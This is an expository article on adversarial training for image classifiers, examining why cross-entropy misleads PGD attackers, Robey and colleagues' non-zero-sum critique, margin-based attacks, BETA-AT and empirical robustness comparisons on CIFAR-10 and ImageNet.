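# Adversarial training as a non-zero-sum game and the critique of its surrogate loss

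## What does adversarial training do, and why does it use a substitute loss?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs will often give a wrong answer when someone alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training runs this kind of attack during training. At every step, a program searches for a damaging change to each training image, and the classifier learns from the changed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form. The goal is for the classifier to give the right answer, but the attack and the training both use a substitute for that goal called cross-entropy, a smooth measure of how badly the classifier did. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum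 Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) argued that this substitute is suitable for training the classifier but misleading when used to search for attacks.

### Scores, errors and margins

CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs often used in this research, has ten classes, including cat, dog, ship and truck. A classifier for it takes an image $x$ and computes ten raw scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$, called logits. It predicts the class with the highest logit. For example, if a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes, the classifier correctly predicts "cat".

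The classification error, or 0-1 loss, is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the cat photograph has a loss of 0. The average of this loss over a test set is the error rate.

The negative margin gives a finer reading of the same scores. For each wrong class $j$ it is the logit of that class minus the logit of the correct class $y$:

$$M_j = f_j(x) - f_y(x).$$

For the cat photograph, the negative margin is 2 − 4 = −2 for dog and −4 for each of the other incorrect classes. If some $M_j$ is positive, class $j$ scores higher than the correct class and the classifier is wrong. The classification error therefore depends only on whether the largest of the nine margins is positive.

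Cross-entropy needs probabilities. The classifier gets them by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, and cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the correct class receives. Here $e^4$ is about 54.6, $e^2$ about 7.4, and the eight zeros contribute 1 each, for a total of 70. Cat gets a probability of 0.78 and the cross-entropy is 0.25. A little algebra puts the same quantity in terms of the margins:

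$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{M_j}\Big).$$

All nine margins feed into cross-entropy, in other words, while the classification error ignores every margin but the largest.

An attacker now adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the image. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\eta$ in a stated norm. The usual choice for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures a change by its largest single entry. Each colour value may then move by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range. These changes are small, but a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers together. Suppose the right adjustment brings the logits to 2.5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for the rest. The margin for dog is now +0.5, the classification error is 1 and the cross-entropy has risen to 1.20. The altered photograph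 is an adversarial example, meaning an input changed within the budget so that the classifier gets it wrong.

### Why training minimises a stand-in

Neural networks learn by gradient steps. At each step, the training program works out how a small change to each weight would alter the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. This procedure can't use the classification error as its loss, because the error's gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the points where the error jumps. For example, if a small change to the weights raises the altered cat photograph's score for cat from 2.5 to 2.6 and lowers its score for dog from 3 to 2.95, the network is closer to the right answer, but it still answers "dog" and the error is still 1. The problem isn't limited to gradient methods. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and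 Risk Bounds*, point out that minimising the average 0-1 loss directly is computationally intractable for many classes of functions.

The nudge does lower cross-entropy, from 1.20 to 1.10. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to each logit is that class's probability, with 1 subtracted for the correct class. For the altered photograph, the slopes are −0.70 for cat, +0.50 for dog and about +0.02 for each of the others, so a gradient descent step raises the cat logit and lowers the dog logit far more than those for ship or truck.

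A loss that replaces the classification error in this way is called a surrogate loss. One reason to minimise a surrogate is that it bounds the error from above. If the loss on every image is at least as large as the error, the average loss is at least as large as the error rate, so reducing the average loss lowers the upper bound on the error rate.

Cross-entropy with natural logarithms is not quite an upper bound on the classification error. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 3.1 for dog and −5 for everything else, and the correct class is cat. The classifier is wrong, so the error is 1, but cat has a probability of 0.47 and the cross-entropy is only 0.75. Whenever the classifier is wrong, some other class has at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Dividing by $\ln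 2$ (or, equivalently, taking logarithms to base 2) therefore restores the bound, and 0.75 becomes 1.08. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for two-class problems, a positive factor of this kind exists for every surrogate that meets a basic condition they define. Robey and colleagues count cross-entropy among the upper bounds without mentioning the factor. This doesn't affect their argument, because multiplying a function by a positive constant doesn't change where its minimum or maximum lies. The factor does matter when someone uses the bound to calculate an error rate. An average cross-entropy of 0.14 guarantees an error rate of at most about 20%, not 14%.

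An upper bound is of limited use on its own, because it can be far above the quantity it bounds. *Tighter bounds lead to improved classifiers* (Le Roux, 2016) studies a related bound for a classifier that samples its answer from its predicted probabilities. With ten classes, the bound is 0.67 plus a tenth of the cross-entropy. For the first cat photograph, such a classifier has a 0.22 chance of answering wrongly, while the bound is 0.69. Le Roux found that this bound loosens as training proceeds and that tightening it during training gives better classifiers.

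The stronger reason to trust surrogates in ordinary training is a theorem by Bartlett and colleagues. For two classes, write $R(f)$ for the error rate of a classifier $f$ and $R^*$ for the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, and write $R_\phi(f)$ and $R_\phi^*$ for the same two quantities under a surrogate $\phi$. Then

$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*,$$

where $\psi$ is a function that one can compute from the surrogate. For the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, $\psi(t) = t$: a classifier within 0.02 of the best possible hinge loss is within 0.02 of the best possible error rate. For the exponential loss $\psi(t) = 1 - \sqrt{1 - t^2}$, and the same shortfall of 0.02 allows an excess error of up to 0.20. The inequality has force only if the surrogate is "classification-calibrated", which means that, at any input where one class is likelier than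 the other, siding with the less likely class always costs strictly more surrogate loss than the best available score. A convex surrogate passes this test exactly when it has a negative slope at a margin of zero, and the two-class form of cross-entropy does. Given calibration, a sequence of classifiers that approaches the best surrogate loss also approaches the best error rate.

That theorem compares a classifier with the best of all possible functions, but a real network can represent only some functions and is trained on only a finite sample. Later work has closed much of this gap, so the substitution is well justified for unperturbed data. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) bounds the 0-1 error of a classifier chosen from a restricted set of functions by minimising a cross-entropy-type loss on a finite sample, for any number of classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025)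 develops the multi-class theory further.

### The problem with an attacker inside it

With an attacker present, the goal becomes a low error rate on the worst perturbation of every image. In symbols, with $\theta$ for the network's weights and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal to 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, the ideal problem is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big\{ \arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta)_i \neq y \big\} \Big].$$

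For one image, the inner maximum is 1 if any perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong, and 0 otherwise. The expectation averages this over images, and the outer minimization finds the weights with the lowest average. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack. It can only overstate how well a network does on the ideal problem, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would succeed. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that was right on 87.3% of clean test images and on 45.8% under their most effective attack. The inner maximum was therefore 1 for at least 54.2% of the images.

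The ideal problem inherits the flat 0-1 loss, now in two places. The trainer cannot take gradient steps on the weights and the attacker cannot take them on the pixels. The standard remedy puts cross-entropy in both:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\eta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta), y\big) \Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues defended this version by arguing that a small worst-case loss rules out a successful attack. By the scaling above, if the cross-entropy stays below 0.69 for every allowed perturbation of the cat photograph, none of them fools the classifier. But attack programs can only find high values of the loss, not prove that they have found the highest, so a low loss under attack doesn't guarantee that the classifier is safe.

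### One training step

A step begins with a small batch of images and the current weights. The first half is the inner problem, the search for the worst perturbation of each image while the weights stay fixed. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss here. It starts from a random perturbation inside the budget, computes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to every colour value, and moves each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Then it cuts back anything that has left the budget. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, a paper better known for documenting the late fall in test robustness called robust overfitting, write the update in a form equivalent to

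$$\eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big).$$

If a colour value starts at 120, the budget allows anything from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 123 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 2 take it to 125, 127 and then 129, which clipping returns to 128, where it stays. Mądry and colleagues took seven such steps per image on CIFAR-10. PGD-10, which has since become a common choice, takes ten.

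The second half of the step is ordinary training on the perturbed images. The program computes the cross-entropy at $x + \eta$, takes its gradient with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the opposite direction. Then it draws the next batch and starts again.

Training aims to reduce the worst-case loss, but the weight update treats $\eta$ as a constant, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this. Under suitable conditions, one can find the gradient of a maximum by locating the maximiser and differentiating there as if it were fixed. For example, let the loss be $(\theta + \eta)^2$ with $\eta$ between −1 and 1, and let $\theta = 1$. The worst $\eta$ is 1, where the loss is 4 and its slope in $\theta$ is also 4. Lowering $\theta$ by 0.1 should therefore cut the worst-case loss by about 0.4,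 and it does, to 3.61. If the attack returned $\eta = -1$ instead, the loss and slope would both be 0, so the update would leave $\theta$ unchanged even though the worst-case loss is 4.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, because common components such as ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. The evidence that adversarial training works anyway is empirical. In the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, an ordinarily trained network for handwritten digits errs on about 1% of clean test images and 71% of attacked ones. Adversarial training reduces the second figure to 2.8%. The tutorial also links the quality of training to how well the attack solves the inner problem. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a weaker attack, a one-step predecessor of PGD, with a large perturbation budget,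 the networks overfitted to that attack's examples and had no robustness to PGD.

They also tested how close PGD comes to the maximum loss. For each of five images from CIFAR-10 and from the digit collection MNIST, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that PGD nearly maximises cross-entropy, but it doesn't show whether the perturbations with the highest cross-entropy are the ones that make the classifier wrong.

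### A game in which the defender moves first

The min-max problem describes a game between two players. The defender chooses the weights to make a single number as low as possible, while the attacker chooses a perturbation for every image to make that number as high as possible. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This is true of both the ideal version, where the number is the error rate, and the practical one, where it is the average cross-entropy.

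Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the defender moves first and the attacker responds with full knowledge of the weights. This order can determine who wins. For example, if the defender has two possible settings and the attacker has two possible perturbations, each of which fools a different setting, whoever moves first always loses. Adversarial training prepares for the case that is harder for the defender, in which the attacker can study the finished classifier before choosing a perturbation.

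Using cross-entropy for both the defender and the attacker keeps the game zero-sum, but the theorems that justify surrogates concern minimisation over inputs that nobody has tampered with. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) showed that no convex surrogate is consistent when an adversary alters the inputs, so approaching the best surrogate loss no longer ensures approaching the best error rate. Robey and colleagues made a more elementary point about the attacker alone. Lowering an upper bound on the error limits the error, but raising the bound need not raise the error. With ten classes, a classifier that is right can have a cross-entropy as high as $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when all its logits are nearly equal, and one that is wrong can have a cross-entropy as low as 0.69. Between those figures, the attacker cannot tell from the loss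 whether the attack has worked, and ranking perturbations by cross-entropy may lead the attacker to choose one that merely leaves the classifier unsure over one that fools it.

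## When does an attacker who maximises cross-entropy miss an adversarial example?

Robey and colleagues call this the problem of "weak attackers". Once cross-entropy is scaled to bound the error, all that follows about the perturbation $\eta^*$ with the highest cross-entropy is

$$\mathbf{1}\big\{\arg\max_i f_\theta(x+\eta^*)_i \neq y\big\} \;\le\; \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\eta), y\big).$$

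The left-hand side can never exceed 1, so the inequality holds trivially once the right-hand side reaches 1. The error at $\eta^*$ may then be 0 even though another perturbation within the budget would fool the classifier. More gradient steps would not fix this, because the attacker is maximising the wrong objective.

The argument so far shows only that a guarantee is missing. It relies only on cross-entropy being an upper bound on the error, and some upper bounds do work for an attacker. One is the multi-class hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 + \max_j M_j)$. It is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong, so it bounds the error from above. Leaving exact ties aside, it is above 1 only when the classifier is wrong. If any adversarial example exists, the perturbation with the highest hinge loss is therefore an adversarial example too. An attacker needs a loss that ranks every wrong output above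 every right one. With three or more classes, cross-entropy doesn't do this, and the paper gives two examples.

### Two examples

The first example compares two possible outputs of a classifier with $K$ classes, using a small offset. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The prediction is right, and the cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.11 = 2.21$. In output B the correct class has 0.49, one wrong class has 0.51 and the rest have zero. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who can reach either output and maximises cross-entropy will choose A, where the prediction is still right.

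The paper describes these outputs as logit vectors, but its losses treat the entries as probabilities. The example needs at least three classes. With two, output A would have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and a loss of 0.67, so the attacker would correctly choose B. The example also doesn't show whether any classifier would produce both outputs for small changes to a single input.

An appendix to the paper settles that with a fully specified classifier. The input is a pair of numbers $(x_1, x_2)$, and the logits for classes 1, 2 and 3 are $-x_2$, $-x_1$ and $x_1$. The starting point is $(0, -1)$, where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker can move to any point within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.8. Increasing $x_2$ lowers the logit of the correct class. Changing $x_1$ raises the logit of one wrong class and lowers that of the other by the same amount.

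After a perturbation $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$ the cross-entropy is

$$\ell = \ln\big(1 + (e^{\eta_1} + e^{-\eta_1})\,e^{\eta_2 - 1}\big).$$

Its maximum lies on the edge of the circle, where $\eta_2 = \sqrt{r^2 - \eta_1^2}$ for a budget $r$. A small sideways move barely changes $e^{\eta_1} + e^{-\eta_1}$, since one term grows about as much as the other shrinks, and it reduces the upward movement. Robey and colleagues read the maximum off a plot, at $\eta_1 = 0$, and calculus confirms it. The logarithm of the quantity to be maximised has slope $\tanh \eta_1 - \eta_1/\sqrt{r^2 - \eta_1^2}$, which is negative for every positive $\eta_1$ as long as $r$ is at most 1. The attacker therefore uses the whole budget to move straight up.

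An attacker who maximises the margin of class 3 solves a simpler problem. That margin is $\eta_1 + \eta_2 - 1$, which grows fastest along the diagonal.

| | Highest cross-entropy | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|
| Point reached | (0, −0.2) | (0.566, −0.434) |
| Logits | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.434, −0.566, 0.566 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.970 | 0.920 |
| Largest margin | −0.2 | +0.131 |
| Prediction | class 1 (right) | class 3 (wrong) |

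The cross-entropy attacker brings the scores of both wrong classes close to the correct class's score, but neither overtakes it. The margin attacker ignores class 2 and gets class 3's score above the correct class's.

The cross-entropy attacker misses an adversarial example when the budget $r$ is between about 0.707 and 1. The largest margin within reach is $r\sqrt{2} - 1$, so no adversarial example exists until $r$ passes 0.707. The cross-entropy attacker moves straight up, which leaves class 1 ahead until $r$ reaches 1. Above 1, both attackers succeed.

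Whether the attacker misses an adversarial example also depends on the shape of the budget. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is usual for images, the attacker can change $x_1$ and $x_2$ by the full amount at once, and both attackers go to the same corner of the square. With other weights, the cross-entropy attacker can still fail. Suppose the logits are 0.3, $x_1 - x_2/2$ and $x_2 - x_1/2$, with class 1 correct, a starting point of $(0,0)$ and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3. The highest cross-entropy, 1.00, is at $(0.3, 0.3)$, where both wrong classes have a logit of 0.15 and the prediction is still right. At $(0.3, -0.3)$ the cross-entropy is only 0.97, but class 2 has a logit of 0.45, so the model predicts it instead of class 1.

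### Cross-entropy as a soft maximum

To see how large the problem can get, go back to the formula for cross-entropy in terms of the margins:

$$\ell = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{M_j}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is a sum of $K$ positive terms, so it is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large. If $M$ is the largest margin, it follows that

$$\max(0, M) \;\le\; \ell \;\le\; \max(0, M) + \ln K.$$

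Functions of this kind are called soft maximums. Their value is the largest entry plus an amount that depends on how many other entries are close to it. The attacker can raise the scores of many wrong classes to just below that of the correct class, which increases the loss without changing the prediction.

With two classes there is only one wrong class and one margin, $M$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ln(1 + e^M)$. This loss rises whenever $M$ rises, so an attacker who maximises it chooses the same perturbation as one who maximises the margin. Their individual steps also agree under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because the gradient of the loss is a positive multiple of the gradient of the margin and PGD uses only the signs. The criticism of the attacker therefore does not apply to two-class problems, except where rounding interferes.

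With $K > 2$ classes, an example is still classified correctly if its cross-entropy is below $\ln 2$, and misclassified if it is above $\ln K$. The loss on a correctly classified example therefore cannot exceed $\ln K$, which is about 6.91 for a thousand classes. The paper's statement that the maximum loss "can be arbitrarily large" while the error is zero is true of upper bounds on the error in general, since a million times the hinge loss is still an upper bound. It is true of cross-entropy only if the number of classes can grow, as it does in the paper's example.

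So an attacker who could find the exact maximum cross-entropy would often get a definite answer. A maximum below $\ln 2$ would prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, while a maximum above $\ln K$ would mean that the input attaining it is adversarial. Only if the maximum fell between these values could the attacker end up with a correctly classified input when an adversarial example existed.

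Even then, the missed example can't be an overwhelming one. Suppose the exact maximiser leaves the classifier right, so that its loss is below $\ln K$, and suppose some other perturbation within the budget reaches a positive margin $M^*$. The loss there is at least $\ln(1 + e^{M^*})$, and it can't exceed the maximum. Hence

$$\ln(1 + e^{M^*}) < \ln K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M^* < \ln(K-1).$$

For the three-class example above, the limit is 0.69 and the missed margin was 0.131. For ten classes the limit is 2.20, which corresponds to a wrong class nine times as probable as the correct one. For two classes it is zero, which agrees with the previous result. The limit can't be lowered without further assumptions, because a classifier could have one perturbation that makes all the classes nearly equally probable and another that puts almost all the probability on two of them. For a particular image,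 the attacker can calculate a tighter limit. If the correct class still has probability $p$ at the exact maximum, then by the same reasoning no margin within the budget exceeds $\ln((1-p)/p)$, which is 0.41 at $p = 0.4$.

Trained networks do produce outputs in this range. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Difference Maximization*, give the logits for two perturbed versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within the usual 8/255 budget. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 30% and its nearest rival has 20%, so the network is right, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the correct class has 35% and the same rival has 57%, so the network is wrong, but with a lower loss of 1.057. The missed margin is 0.50. This is a single chosen image, and 1.196 may not have been the highest loss available for it. Still, the example shows the ordering that Robey and colleagues described,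 on a real network under a standard budget.

An attacker who maximises the margin can't be misled in this way, since on any one image the largest margin is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had already observed that if an adversarial example exists, the highest margin within the budget is positive. However, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, proved that a loss always ranks whole classifiers in the order of their worst-case error only if it is the classification error itself, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. Neither the margin nor cross-entropy meets this condition, so an average of margins is not a measure of robustness.

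### The scale of the logits

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number $s$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it changes cross-entropy and so can change which perturbation the attacker chooses. The limit on a missed margin, measured in the original units, becomes $\ln(K-1)/s$. If the logits in the appendix example are doubled, the cross-entropy attacker moves to about $(0.476, -0.357)$, where class 3 wins, instead of straight up. The attack now works, even though the classifier's decisions and the budget of 0.8 are the same. The misalignment is therefore mainly a danger when the logits are small and the probabilities spread over several classes.

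Large logits cause the opposite trouble. Differentiating the soft-maximum formula gives

$$\nabla_x\, \ell = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,\nabla_x M_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of wrong class $j$. The gradient that PGD follows is a weighted sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes. If several weights are of similar size, the step is a compromise between their directions. If the classifier is very confident, all the weights are close to zero and there may be nothing left to follow. With ten classes and a lead of 20 for the correct class, the loss is at most about 0.00000002, and a program working in 32-bit arithmetic will usually return exactly 0. The best margin within the budget may be large all the same.

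*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traced the failure of several older attacks to gradients that 32-bit arithmetic had rounded to zero. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) found that many images resisted attack only because large logit gaps had driven the loss below $10^{-8}$. It proposes dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss.

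Croce and Hein tested this remedy on a published CIFAR-10 defence by running 100 steps of PGD with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack did next to nothing. Dividing the logits made it far more effective. Smaller logits make the misalignment at the exact maximum worse, so if misalignment had been protecting this network, the division should have weakened the attack. The attack became stronger instead, which means it had been failing because the gradient was almost entirely zero.

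### Getting stuck

A search can also fail when the gradient is usable, by stopping at a local maximum that isn't the highest. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. One wrong class overtakes the correct class near the left end of the allowed perturbation range. The other gains on the correct class towards the right end but never overtakes it. If an attack that maximises the largest margin of a wrong class over the correct one starts in the right half, it moves right and stops at an input that is still classified correctly. It succeeds half the time with one random starting point and 75% of the time with two.

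Gowal and colleagues then drew random linear classifiers of this kind a million times. Where an adversarial example existed, an ordinary PGD attack with two tries found one in 96.16% of cases. The figure fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. Maximising each wrong class's margin separately succeeded every time, and they prove that this always works for linear classifiers.

The attacker in the toy problem was already using the largest margin, so the right objective does not protect against a bad starting point. Trying more starting points helps in the toy problem, but Gowal and colleagues found that it soon stopped helping ordinary PGD on four robust CIFAR-10 networks. They take this as a sign that, for some images, gradient ascent reaches an adversarial example from hardly any starting point.

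### Which failure matters more on trained networks?

Without a certified maximum, researchers can only infer the share of failures due to misalignment. One approach is to compare a cross-entropy attack with other attacks. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD with cross-entropy left 44.75% of images correctly classified, and AutoAttack left 44.04%. The cross-entropy attack therefore missed known adversarial examples for only 0.7% of the images, whatever the cause. On the network of Rice and colleagues, the difference was 3.6 points.

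Some other defences gave very different results. The network whose logits were rescaled kept 79.67% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under AutoAttack. Another fell from 89.48% to zero. Such large gaps seem to accompany abnormal logits or gradients. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examined both in 19 robust models and found four unusual. Cross-entropy PGD differed from stronger attacks by more than 7% on those four, and its estimates of robustness were considerably more accurate on the other 15.

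In a closer test, *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) ran the same improved PGD on 29 leading robust models and changed only the loss. On nine of ten CIFAR-10 models, the margin loss lowered measured accuracy by 0.8 to 2.1 points more than cross-entropy did, and on the tenth by 5.3 points more. On eight models for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the difference was 1.2 to 4.5 points. This is about what one would expect if misalignment grew with the number of classes.

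The pattern does not hold on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The two losses were within about a point of each other on ten of eleven models, and cross-entropy was stronger on six. The limit on a missed margin is more than three times as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, but it describes the worst case, in which every wrong class ties with the correct one. On most images, probably only a few wrong classes score close to the correct one. ImageNet's smaller perturbation budget, 4/255, may also contribute.

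Attacks that use no gradients also help separate the causes. Square Attack changes random square patches of an image and keeps the changes that improve its objective, so a vanishing gradient can't affect it. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) reports results for this attack on an ordinarily trained ImageNet network, with up to 15,000 tries per image. It succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin. The median successful attack took about as long with either loss, so the difference lies in the harder images. The cross-entropy attack's success rate rose to 98.0% when it ran briefly and then targeted only the wrong class that was leading at that point.

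The objective clearly matters here, although probably not through misalignment at the exact maximum. An undefended network is easy to fool with a budget of 8/255, and the best margins within reach may be well above the limit of 6.9. More likely, an attack rewarded for progress towards any class wastes tries by drifting between classes. On two adversarially trained networks, Tariolle and Yger found no significant benefit from choosing a target. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 tries or had still not succeeded when it ended, though the sample was only 50 images.

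Margin attacks also miss adversarial examples. If they always reached the exact maximum of the margin, no other loss could find an example they had missed. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the margin was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models, and attacks that switched between the two during a run were stronger than either alone. The most robust of the ordinary single networks that Xie and colleagues tested on ImageNet kept 59.25% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack, 59.63% under the margin attack and 57.26% under AutoAttack. Both single-loss attacks had missed adversarial examples for about 2% of the images, and switching from cross-entropy to the margin did not recover them. A third loss, which measures the gap between the correct class and its strongest rival in probabilities instead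 of logits, recovered most of them and lowered accuracy to 57.85% with the same search.

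## Does standard adversarial training lose its guarantees?

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues go much further, arguing under the heading "ineffective defenders" that training on the perturbations this attacker finds "does not guarantee any improvement in robustness". Their abstract states that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on the trained classifier's robustness.

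If the attacker finds the exact maximum, the loss that standard adversarial training minimises is still an upper bound on the worst-case error rate, so it goes too far to say that the method loses its guarantees. The bound holds even on images that the classifier still gets right under the attacker's chosen perturbation. "Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game" proposes BETA-AT, which minimises a tighter bound. Its attacker looks for the perturbation with the largest margin, and its defender minimises cross-entropy at that perturbation. It is harder to say whether minimising either bound also minimises the worst-case error, because that depends on the data.

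### The bound survives

For any classifier and image, the highest cross-entropy loss within the perturbation budget, divided by $\ln 2$, is at least as large as the worst-case error. This holds because the scaled loss is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the classifier is wrong. If some perturbation within the budget makes the classifier wrong, the worst-case error is 1 and the highest scaled loss is at least 1. If no perturbation does, the worst-case error is 0, and the highest scaled loss can't be lower than that.

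This argument does not depend on whether the perturbation with the highest loss is adversarial. The highest loss bounds the error at every perturbation in the budget, which is what a defender needs. Robey and colleagues compare the highest loss with the error at the perturbation that produces it, and they present this comparison as the only conclusion available, which is true only for that one perturbation.

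BETA-AT's objective lies between the two quantities. If an adversarial example exists, the perturbation with the largest margin is one, so the scaled loss there is at least 1. And because this is just one of the allowed perturbations, the loss there can't exceed the highest loss. Write $R(\theta)$ for the worst-case error rate of a classifier with weights $\theta$, $B(\theta)$ for BETA-AT's average scaled loss and $S(\theta)$ for the standard one. Averaging over images gives

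$$R(\theta) \;\le\; B(\theta) \;\le\; S(\theta).$$

In the three-class example with a budget of 0.8, the worst-case error is 1, and the scaled loss is 1.33 for BETA-AT and 1.40 for standard training. Although the cross-entropy attacker finds no adversarial example, the loss of 1.40 is still above the worst-case error, so it doesn't make the model look more robust than it is.

The two bounds always differ by less than $\ln(K-1)$ when there are more than two classes, or 2.20 for ten classes before scaling. If the largest margin within the budget is $M^*$, the cross-entropy at BETA-AT's perturbation is at least $\ln(1 + e^{M^*})$. The highest cross-entropy is at most $\ln(1 + (K-1)e^{M^*})$, a value it reaches only if every wrong class has margin $M^*$ at the same perturbation.

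With two classes, the difference is zero because both attackers choose the same perturbation. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) use this fact in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* for any loss that never increases as the correct class's lead grows. Standard adversarial training and BETA-AT therefore minimise the same function in two-class problems, so theorems about one apply to the other.

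With more classes, BETA-AT offers a guarantee at least as good as the standard one. Let $\theta_B$ and $\theta_S$ be the weights that minimise $B$ and $S$. Then

$$R(\theta_B) \le B(\theta_B) \le B(\theta_S) \le S(\theta_S).$$

$\theta_B$ isn't necessarily the more robust classifier. BETA-AT could produce a network with a bound of 0.5 and a true worst-case error of 0.4, while standard training produces one with a bound of 0.6 and a true error of 0.3.

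The same gap explains why the complaint about defenders is partly right. Suppose training lowers the average scaled loss from 0.9 to 0.6. The worst-case error rate is now at most 60%, but it could have risen from 20% to 50%. So lowering the loss doesn't guarantee a lower error rate. BETA-AT doesn't guarantee this either, nor does ordinary training on unperturbed images, which Robey and colleagues regard as sound. The case for ordinary training relies on a further theorem by Bartlett and colleagues, which connects the lowest loss with the lowest error.

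### When the search stops short

All of this assumes that the attacker solves the inner problem exactly, which PGD isn't guaranteed to do. In the three-class example, the starting point has a cross-entropy of 0.551, or 0.80 after scaling. If an attack failed to move from there, the computed loss would be 0.80, below the worst-case error of 1.

BETA-AT has the same weakness. Its attack may stop at a perturbation with a negative margin even though another perturbation within the budget has a positive one. In that case, neither computed average bounds the worst-case error, and their order can reverse if one search works better than the other. The computed loss still bounds the error at the perturbations the attack found.

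Some training methods avoid the problem by calculating an upper limit on the worst-case loss instead of searching for it. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) lists several for deep networks. If the limit is valid, it also bounds the robust error, whether or not an attack finds the maximum.

A reviewer raised the question of inexact solutions when Robey and colleagues submitted their paper to NeurIPS in 2023. According to the response notes they posted online, *A message to the AC*, the reviewer pointed out that their central proposition assumes an exact solution, which is unattainable for neural networks. They agreed that nobody can solve the inner problem to global optimality, whether the attacker maximises the classification error, cross-entropy or the margin. They also listed five established training methods whose papers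 prove no such guarantee. They wrote that they aimed to find the correct optimisation problem, and that proving an algorithm solves it was a separate matter.

That is a reasonable defence of BETA-AT, but it applies equally to standard adversarial training. Both methods minimise a bound on the robust error when solved exactly, but the programs people run don't do this for either method.

### The dispute over "fundamentally flawed"

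The same reviewer called it "a bit exaggerated" to say that using a surrogate loss is "fundamentally flawed", and asked for a more moderate version of the claim. According to *A message to the AC*, the authors replied that the reviewer had already accepted that BETA-AT eliminates robust overfitting and that it differs from standard training only in the attacker's objective. They argued that the surrogate in the attacker's objective must therefore be the flaw that causes robust overfitting.

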